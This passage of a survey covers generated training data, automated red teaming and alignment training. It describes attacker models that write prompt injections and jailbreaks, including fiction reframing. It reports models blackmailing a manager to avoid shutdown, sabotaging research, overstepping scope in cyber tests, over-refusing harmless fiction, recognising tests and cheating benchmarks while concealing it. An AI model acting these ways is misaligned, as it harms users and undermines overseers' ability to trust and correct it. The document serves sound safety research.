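The bias was therefore larger when a model did both jobs. It was small or absent when the texts were in English. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' command of the language. All three write varied text in English, but in Bemba each produces its own repetitive patterns, which it handles better than the other two do.

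They report a similar contrast between languages in open-ended conversation on average, but GPT-4.1's bias was about the same for English prompts (0.205) as for Bemba ones (0.218). Frontier models also ranked much weaker models fairly consistently, so a self-written test may be good enough when quality differs greatly. It is least reliable for choosing between similar models or detecting a small gain from training.

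The same objection applies to a good score on prompts held out from a generated set. Held-out prompts test whether the model has learned more than the exact training examples, but they share the generator's omissions and possibly its wrong answers. The problem also matters in safety work, where the model that writes attacks or training scenarios may also write the tests, as later sections describe.

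### Repeated rounds

Small distortions grow when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose a generator starts with the correct mix of tenant requests, but each round raises every share to the power 1.5 and rescales the shares to total 100%. Sampling at a temperature of about 0.67 would do this if the generator chose the kind of request in a single step and the next model reproduced the resulting mix exactly.

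| Round | Repairs | Rent and deposits | Eviction | Threats to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 0.15% | 0.00009% |

Of 10,000 prompts, 100 would be about threats at the start, 15 after one round and probably one or none after two. After k rounds, each original share is raised to the power 1.5ᵏ, so the loss accelerates.

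Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (*Nature*, 2024). As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result, indiscriminate training on generated content causes "irreversible defects". Rare events disappear from the model's output, and its behaviour becomes narrower. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it.

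A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a model learns only one number, the average of n real records, and its estimate has an error variance of v. It generates n new records around that estimate, and the next model learns from those alone. Each new estimate adds another v, so after ten estimates the variance is 10v. If every model instead learns from all the records so far, the new records make up a smaller and smaller part of the total. Estimate number i then adds only v/i²:

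total variance = v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

After ten estimates the total is 1.55v, and it never exceeds about 1.64v however many rounds follow.

There is now broad agreement that models collapse when synthetic data completely replaces real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacement causes collapse in a simplified statistical model, and argues that even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

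These claims are compatible if they answer different questions. Some researchers ask whether errors grow without limit, while others ask whether the model does as well as one trained on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions of collapse vary, and defines it as performing clearly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

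The tenant example can meet one definition but not the other. If 10% of each round's training set consisted of real requests, the share of threats would settle at about 0.10%, a tenth of their share in real use, instead of falling to zero. Adding real data therefore keeps a type of request from disappearing but doesn't necessarily restore its real share.

Keeping old generated data is a weaker safeguard. *R-Diverse* stores and reuses model-written questions along with their pseudo-labels, so a wrong label can return in later rounds.

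### Why checking can add information

Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, which is the case for optimism about generated data. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, a person might have to try 24 prime numbers in turn, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A program that does the multiplication shows which of the generator's guesses are right, which is information the generator lacked.

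If a solver finds the right answer in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A perfect verifier would find a correct attempt if there was one, while a vote would usually choose a more common wrong answer. A reliable verifier would also reverse the advantages in the landlord example, giving each of the three correct attempts +1.53 and each of the seven wrong ones −0.65.

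An imperfect verifier can still be useful. If 10% of the answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, then 69% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it accepts half the wrong ones, only 18% are. A model that judges its own answers can also add information if it is better at recognising mistakes than at avoiding them. But it can't correct a mistake that it makes both when answering and when checking.

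For some important questions, checking an answer is no easier than writing one. An adviser can quickly confirm that a housing law cited in a piece of advice exists, but judging whether a frightened tenant can safely follow that advice requires much the same knowledge as writing it.

A reliable check also can't make up for an unsuitable range of prompts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* compares self-play methods on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

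| Method | Main source of correct answers | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | majority vote | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| *Absolute Zero* | running code | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| SPICE | source documents | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| R-Few | majority vote, plus about 11,600 human examples | 50.7% | 56.7% |

*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, scored slightly lower than R-Zero despite having more reliable answers. A likely reason is that all its tasks involve code, while most of the benchmarks test other skills. The methods with outside material did best, but that material affects both the questions the proposer writes and the answers, so the table can't separate the two benefits. The scores for *Absolute Zero* and SPICE also come from a different paper.

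### Checks that break the circle

A developer can bring in outside information in several ways, each of which detects different errors.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Wrong calculations and programs that fail their tests | Badly chosen tests, and anything a program can't test |
| Source documents | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support | Errors in the document, and questions it doesn't address |
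| A sample labelled by people | Errors that all the models share, and how common they are | Rare errors, and mistakes the labellers make |
| A judge from another family | Errors and preferences peculiar to one family of models | Errors common to most models |
| A held-out set of real prompts | Missing kinds of request, unfamiliar wording and inflated scores | Situations that the records don't contain |

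Running code is not an independent check if the generator also writes the tests. A model that misunderstands a task can write a program and a test with the same misunderstanding, and the program will pass. For the tenant assistant, code could check a calculation of rent arrears or a notice period if a person had confirmed the rule behind it.

Several generators can check one another, though comparing their answers can't expose an error that they all make. To improve self-written benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues had models combine their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and compare answers. They also gave more weight to benchmarks whose results agreed with those of the whole group. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

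Human labels can expose such errors. If advisers check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 30 wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 10% and 20%. They should also check some questions on which all the model's answers agreed, since the model may have given the same wrong answer each time.

Human judgements can also correct a judge model. Li and colleagues collected human comparisons of responses, some of them from models trained on GPT-4's output. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred responses from these models and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the others. The difference was 17.8 points, and 18.3 after they changed the judge's instructions to reduce the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

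Real prompts are the most direct test of whether training has helped with real use, but people have to write or approve the correct responses. Developers must also keep the test prompts out of the seeds and examples given to the generator. A random quarter of the housing organisation's 2,000 logged requests would contain only about five threats, too few to show whether the assistant handles them well. The organisation could instead set aside half of its roughly 20 recorded threats for testing, but that would leave only about ten to guide the generator.

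## Generating prompts that make the model fail

Ten recorded threats can guide a generator, but they can't show every way in which the tenant assistant might mishandle a message from someone in danger. A developer can also search for prompts that the assistant handles badly. This is called red teaming, and a language model can do much of it. One model, the attacker, writes a prompt x, the target model responds, and a judge or a program decides whether the response is a failure. Let F(x) be the share of the target's responses to x that fail, and a(x) the probability that the attacker writes x. Reinforcement learning then tries to make this as large as possible:

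attacker's objective = Σₓ a(x) · F(x) − β · D

D and β again stand for drift from the starting model and the weight of the penalty on it.

The developer collects the prompts that made the target fail and trains it to respond well to them. Good responses may come from people, from the target itself when a program prompts it to refuse, or from written principles, as in Constitutional AI, which the next section covers. The developer can also reward the target for resisting attacks. Unlike the proposer in proposer–solver training, an attacker gets the most reward from prompts on which the target always fails. The target learns little from such prompts through reinforcement learning alone, so some methods also train it on examples of good responses.

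### Red teaming in 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it judged the replies. The questions, replies and judgments therefore all came from one family of models, although the judge was trained on a dataset in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

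The researchers compared four ways of writing questions:

- Gopher continued a numbered list headed as questions to ask someone.
- Gopher saw five of these questions as examples, chosen to favour those that had drawn offensive replies.
- The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had worked.
- They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for more offensive replies.

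The second method strongly favoured successful questions when choosing examples. It chose each question with probability proportional to exp(10r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1.

The plain list produced 500,000 different questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a somewhat heavier penalty on drift, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

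People and models also found different failures. The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those in the plain list. Perez and colleagues warned that a biased attacker will neglect some subjects and a biased judge will miss some failures. They recommended generating hundreds of thousands of questions and examining even small groups of failures. Generating more questions helps only with subjects the attacker at least sometimes writes about.

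### A grid of risks and styles

One answer to this narrowing is to make attacks compete only with others of the same kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) does this with a grid. One side lists types of risk, such as violence or self-harm, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play or false claims of authority. Ten of each would give 100 cells. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the method, which fills the grid as follows:

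1. The program picks an existing prompt and a cell to fill.
2. A model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the old one.
4. The target responds, and a judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful response keeps the cell.

A very effective pattern can displace prompts only in its own cell, so the "invisible" questions would have filled one or a few cells instead of most of the set. Samvelyan reports that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

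Keeping one prompt per cell limits the number of prompts to the number of cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every sufficiently harmful prompt that differs enough from the others. This gives more examples of each kind but no new kinds. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that its categories are fixed in advance. It therefore has the same weakness as the tenant grid, where a situation left out of the categories has no cell.

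The starting prompts can also restrict the search. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that attacks produced by rewriting seed prompts stayed close to the seeds in meaning. They gave their attacker a persona instead of a seed. They tried its prompts on six fairly small models and trained another model, the verifier, to predict how many of the six a prompt would defeat. Unlike the program checks described earlier, this verifier's score is a model's prediction. The attacker then rewrote the low-scoring prompts.

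AutoRed's 820 top-scoring prompts drew harmful responses from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Four public sets of human-written prompts each drew harmful responses from either model at most 3.2% of the time. This comparison favours AutoRed, because Diao and colleagues selected its prompts for their predicted success, while the public sets were older and the models' developers may already have trained on them. It also doesn't show that personas widened the range of risks, since an attacker can succeed often with only a few kinds of attack.

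### Retraining the target during the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) change the target model instead of the attacker's instructions. They periodically train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. They also reset the attacker to its starting state, so that its earlier training doesn't bias it toward the old attacks.

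The formula for mode collapse shows why this works. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally likely at first, the target fails on 90% of one and 50% of the other, and β is 0.1. Under the attacker's best distribution, the first kind is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. If retraining cuts the target's failure rate on the first kind to 5%, the same formula makes the second kind e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times as likely as the first.

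The researchers added this procedure to GFlowNet training, an existing method that rewards an attacker for sampling many successful prompts instead of only the best one. They then trained one copy of the target on prompts from ordinary GFlowNet training and another on prompts from the new version, and tested each copy against the other version's attacks. The new version's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on the new version's prompts. The periodic retraining added about 6% to the training time, and the variety of the prompts levelled off after five rounds.

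Yun and colleagues also found that average embedding distance could miss a collapse in diversity. Ordinary GFlowNet prompts looked fairly diverse by that measure, but the printed examples were all questions about how to find out where someone lives. The researchers therefore measured how often pairs of prompts belonged to different categories of harm, and the new method did better. The categories came from Llama Guard 2, which was also used to reward the attacker and score the tests, so both the search and the measurement could miss a harm outside those categories.

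One of the new method's published attacks is "Is it wrong to dislike someone from a different race?" A person could ask this sincerely, and a useful answer would explain why prejudice is wrong. The training procedure instead has the target model generate a refusal to each collected prompt, then trains the model on those refusals. The researchers checked for side effects with six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

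### GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the same general approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker model that started from GPT-5.5 and received about as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's recent commercial models. It mainly writes prompt injections, which are meant to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct injection is a message meant to override the developer's instructions, while an indirect one is placed in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page.

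The researchers built most of the training situations from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models browsing, coding and office work. In each one, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the target reveal private data, and a place where it may insert text. It can try drafts on the target and revise them before submitting one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the malicious goal, unless automatic checks find that it changed something a real attacker couldn't. The target earns its reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.

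The attacker and its target train at the same time. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many models with different weaknesses. Attacks that succeeded against one of nine models often failed against the other eight. The attacker had evidently learned to look for each model's weaknesses instead of relying on one attack that worked everywhere.

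*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that in the main test GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers. The test used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to attack models, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Part of GPT-Red's lead came from being able to try drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could test drafts first. GPT-5.1 was also an old target, and GPT-Red may have encountered it in training. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

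GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, the researchers split a set of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the finished model.

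| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks written by people for the 2025 competition | 0% |
| The stronger half of the attacks, and the datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

Some of the remaining failures in these tests are marking errors. The result for human attacks is encouraging because GPT-Red did not write them, but the people who did were targeting earlier models and could not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, a known class, succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model. OpenAI says that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

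### What the 0.05% figure measures

The measured failure rate is the sum in the attacker's objective, Σₓ a(x) · F(x), so it leaves out any kind of attack that GPT-Red never writes. Suppose GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red writes and on 50% of a kind that it never writes. If that kind made up 1% of real attacks, the overall failure rate would be about 0.55%, eleven times the measured rate. But once real attackers learned which kind worked, they would use it every time, and the rate would approach 50%.

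They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Attempts of the same kind are not independent in practice, so this calculation only illustrates why a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection.

The 0.05% figure has the weakness of any test written by the model that generated the training data. The last row of the table is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, although GPT-Red wrote those attacks too, and they are indirect injections, while the 0.05% is for direct ones.

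TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's figures come from its own test framework and rightly calls for independent testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested the safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals, which worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. Forkast, a news site, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol too, but this account is second-hand. Jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injection, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's injection figures. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, has had less training on jailbreaks, as well as on images and attacks spread over several messages.

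### Refusing harmless fiction

A narrow set of attacks can also make a model refuse too much. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. They gave it no examples of attacks. Its reward multiplied two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = how fully the target complied × how well the response served the original request

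Multiplying the two scores keeps the attacker from getting a high combined score by rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one. The target may comply fully with the harmless version, which gives a first score of 0.9, but the response does little for the original request, so the second score is 0.1. The product is 0.09, whereas the average would be 0.5. The attacker learned to present requests as fiction, role play or imagined scenarios because these often worked.

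The researchers then trained the target on about 800 successful rewrites. Reinforcement learning alone got it to refuse only 48% of them, because it complied with many prompts every time. So they sampled many responses, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the target on them, together with harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset.

Training on the rewrites protected the target fairly well against five attack methods that were not used in training. A score for how useful the target's responses were to an attacker fell by 43.2% on average. Training on attacks from PAIR, an existing method, reduced the score by only 28.6%, so the rewrites gave broader protection. However, on one of the two benchmarks, the score for attacks translated into less common languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

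The defended model refused none of 100 harmless Alpaca requests, but its harmless training examples came from the same dataset. It answered only 44.4% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are safe but resemble unsafe ones.

| Kind of harmless prompt | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy questions about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with more than one meaning | 44% |
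| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44% |
| Real forms of discrimination against invented groups | 40% |
| Violent words with a harmless target | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy questions about fictional characters | 16% |
| Harmless contexts such as games and fiction | 8% |

These results were measured after training, and the model may already have refused some of the prompts before it. In an earlier study, GPT-4 refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters. But the pattern matches the attacks closely. If nearly all the fiction in the training set is an attack, refusing fiction earns as much reward as recognising harm, and it is easier to learn. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that their model responds to the framing of a request instead of the user's intent. The model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell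 from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

They argue that this drawback is also the method's strength, because 98% of the jailbreaks in one earlier study involved pretending. That figure doesn't measure how many requests that involve pretending are jailbreaks. If one fictional request in a hundred were an attack, a model that refused 92% of the harmless ones would refuse about 91 harmless requests for every attack. It could also refuse a tenant who writes that her landlord is "bleeding me dry". A likely remedy is to generate harmless prompts in the same styles as the attacks, so that style no longer predicts the right response.

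### Failures that a prompt cannot express

A failure has to pass three steps before adversarial training can correct it:

chance of entering the training set = P(attacker writes the prompt) × P(target fails in training) × P(judge notices)

If any of these is zero, more computation won't help. The first can be zero even for a very capable attacker. Suppose a model behaved badly only when a prompt contained the two prime factors of a particular number hundreds of digits long. The attacker could not write such a prompt without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

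The second can be zero if the target recognises training situations and behaves well only in those. The third can be zero if a response sounds sensible to the judge but harms the user later.

Some failures also occur without hostile text. OpenAI reports that AISI ran a cyber evaluation from July 25, 2026, in which agents had to break into three simulated environments and were told that several systems were off limits. Models went beyond the permitted scope in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker rewarded for planting malicious instructions gets no reward for finding a model that oversteps during an ordinary task. A developer could reward a search for such cases, but would first have to think of them.

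Other failures depend on facts that aren't in the message. Suppose two tenants ask the assistant, in exactly the same words, how to leave a violent partner. One has a private phone, but the other's partner reads her messages. A detailed plan would help the first tenant and could endanger the second. An attacker can write the message, but the text won't show which tenant sent it. Training could teach the assistant to ask whether it is safe to reply in detail, but only if someone has already considered that a partner might be reading the messages.

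## Generating scenarios that teach a model how to behave

Nobody can foresee every hidden circumstance of this kind, so developers also try to teach general principles that a model can apply in unfamiliar situations. They write the principles and have a model generate situations for practising them. An early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses using similar principles, and its choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

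Models wrote most of the prompts, too.

| Kind of prompt | Written by people | Written by a model for fine-tuning | Added by a model for reinforcement learning | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to draw harmful responses | 42,496 | 140,335 | 491,142 | 6% |
| Ordinary requests for help | 135,296 | 0 | 474,300 | 22% |

Bai's team generated the harmful requests for fine-tuning by showing a base model a few examples, much as in Self-Instruct. The requests were chat messages, which suited assistants that could only chat.

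### Safety prompts without tools

By 2025, assistants could also read email, run programs and act on their own. Anthropic used a set of fictional scenarios to test how they behaved in this role. In one, a model working for a company learns that it is about to be shut down and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers often tried to blackmail the manager. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it deliberately offers an opportunity to misbehave.

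Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute misbehavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in what their safety training covered. Nearly all the safety prompts were conversations without tools. The researchers suggest that in situations the training didn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, although the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

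They first tried the obvious remedy, training on scenarios similar to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, had Claude respond, and used a judge to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted the temptation. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those transcripts. The table shows how often models then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

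| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set helped surprisingly little, even though every response in it was safe. In many of the responses, Claude just did its task or declined without much explanation. To get better responses, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules when sampling, then removed them before training. With the instructions, Claude explained why it would not misbehave, and the trained model learned to do the same without the instructions.

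Even so, training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training of this kind can therefore hide misalignment from the test without removing it.

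### Advice on ethical dilemmas

In the smallest set in the table, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI itself is never tempted to do wrong. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. For the tenant assistant, a comparable prompt might come from someone who could get a flat by inventing a reference from a former landlord. The assistant would have to explain why inventing the reference is wrong and what the tenant could do instead, but it wouldn't have to act itself.

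Kutasov and colleagues generated the set as follows:

1. Claude read Anthropic's constitution, a long document on how Claude should behave, and a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers. It then listed relevant principles.
2. For each principle, it listed types of prompt and wrote a scenario for each type.
3. It turned each scenario into a system prompt and a user's message.
4. It reviewed the draft with a trial response and rewrote the prompt.
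5. It answered the new prompt, with part of the constitution added to its instructions.
6. A new instance of Claude compared this answer with the constitution and rewrote it.

Leaving out step 4, the rewriting of prompts, raised misaligned behaviour only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the rewriting of responses, raised it to 19%.

Prompt quality may still matter. Step 4 was partly meant to make the generated users sound human, and its instructions warn that they tend to introduce themselves by name, give too much background and write long, well-organised messages. Removing those habits could help the model respond to real people, or make training seem less like a test, but the honeypot scores don't measure either effect.

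The table also makes the comparison between the two kinds of prompt look cleaner than it is. Without the final rewriting, the advice set did little better than no training, while the honeypot scenarios reached about 3% without it. Kutasov and colleagues report no honeypot set with responses rewritten in the same way, so some of the advice set's 28-fold advantage in size may come from its better responses. Still, the result shows that training prompts can be effective without resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which is better evidence of broad improvement than a score on three scenarios.

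The procedure is close to the circular arrangement described earlier, since Claude writes the prompts, answers them and corrects the answers. People wrote the constitution and built the three honeypot tests, which brings in some outside judgement. But the constitution doesn't guarantee that the prompts cover every situation in which its principles apply, because Claude still has to think of those situations.

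The team also varied another kind of training data, documents that discussed the constitution or told stories about well-behaved AI. They had Claude list about a hundred types of document and then several subtypes of each, which gave several thousand starting points. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The documents contain no prompts to answer, but Kutasov and colleagues say the same branching method works for generating conversations.

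### Adding tools that the task does not need

An easier remedy for missing tool use is to add tools to existing prompts. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages in their harmful chat requests unchanged and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. Some system prompts described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

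They then ran reinforcement learning from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, with and without these altered prompts. Including the altered prompts made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypot tests. In their results, the researchers call the gain small but significant, although their introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial. They changed tools and system prompts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

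The gain is plausible because a model trained only on chat could learn to apply its safety training only when no tools are present. The housing organisation could add a letter-sending tool to each of its 10,000 prompts with a few lines of code. That would make the assistant less likely to learn to behave differently when it has tools, but it wouldn't teach the assistant when it should send a letter to a violent partner's address.

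### Searching for the extent of one failure

Developers can also start from a single bad response and generate prompts to find out how far the problem extends. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates this process. From one example of a failure, its agent proposes a hypothesis, which describes a kind of query that should cause similar failures. Each later hypothesis changes at most two things about an earlier one, and the agent sees how often previous queries caused failures before it proposes more.

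For each hypothesis, a model writes 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless counterparts. In the experiment on sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily, a harmful query is a conversation in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the harmless counterpart, the assistant's first answer was wrong, so the assistant should concede. Including both helps avoid the kind of over-refusal seen in CHASE.

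Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses produce between 1,000 and 1,200 harmful queries and as many harmless ones. The agent uses 70% of the data for training, 20% to choose training settings and 10% for testing. The test hypotheses differ from the training ones, although the same agent proposed them all.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On the final generated sycophancy test, the trained model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and wrongly resisted correction on 1.1% of harmless ones. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure different behaviour, so the gap between their failure rates doesn't show how much the generated test overstated the model's performance. But anyone who looked only at the generated test would have thought sycophancy was almost solved. On an outside test of political neutrality, where higher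 is better, the model's score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, with little change in its general knowledge.

The agent's ability to react to earlier results seems to help. For comparison, the researchers generated ten times as many prompts as they needed in a single pass and kept the 10% that drew the worst responses. A model trained on these prompts still failed on 12.7% of the final test for jailbreaks that combine several simple tricks, well above the 5% target. Training on an existing sycophancy dataset made the model worse, but the training settings had been tuned for A3's data, which put the older dataset at a disadvantage.

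Results were much weaker on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It lost general abilities so easily that the agent made ordinary data 85% of the training mix, and sycophancy failures fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing safety prompts into general post-training instead of adding them afterwards.

### Automated alignment researchers

A more ambitious version lets agents choose the training method as well as the data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave this task to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and the invention of unsupported claims. The agents trained small open models for about 30 minutes at a time and could see the models' scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions.

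For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the trained model achieves:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 therefore counts as 0.25. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a model's shares are 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, their ordinary average is 0.33 but their geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others.

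The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the best method from the search beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so a narrow set of tests can lead agents to fix a failure only narrowly, even if the training prompts are unrestricted.

The agents could not use a stronger model to write their data. In 74% of the 1,601 methods they tried, the target model generated at least some of its own training material. Using more data didn't raise scores. Chen and colleagues collected proposals from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better than the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each automated score was the best of roughly 150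 attempts.

In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 could only create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After testing more than 50 solutions, the agent found a set of about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. The model trained on this set scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full safety training. The agent used the same audit to guide its search, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

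Chen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The method works only for failures that somebody can already measure, and they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive later training on other tasks. Their check on general abilities could miss a loss of around 10 points, and scores for following explicit instructions fell for all ten reported methods. A monitor found cheating in 39 attempts. In ten of these, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to conceal it. None of these ten attempts reached the top three, but an agent that hid its intentions better might well have produced data that looked broad but served mainly to pass the test.

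### How training scenarios can teach a model to recognise tests

If every training scenario looks artificial, a model that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial earns the same reward as one that always behaves well. Training can't separate the two without scenarios that look real, and a model may easily tell artificial scenarios from real ones. GPT-Red's training situations came mostly from tasks OpenAI already used, but a honeypot usually needs an invented company, an invented threat and a convenient opportunity for wrongdoing.

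This also affects measurement. Let r be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises as tests, f₁ its failure rate on those and f₀ its failure rate on the rest:

measured failure rate = r · f₁ + (1 − r) · f₀

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and 15% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 3.8%. If further training raises recognition to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1.7%. Real users, whose requests seldom look like tests, would still see failures close to 15% of the time in comparable situations.

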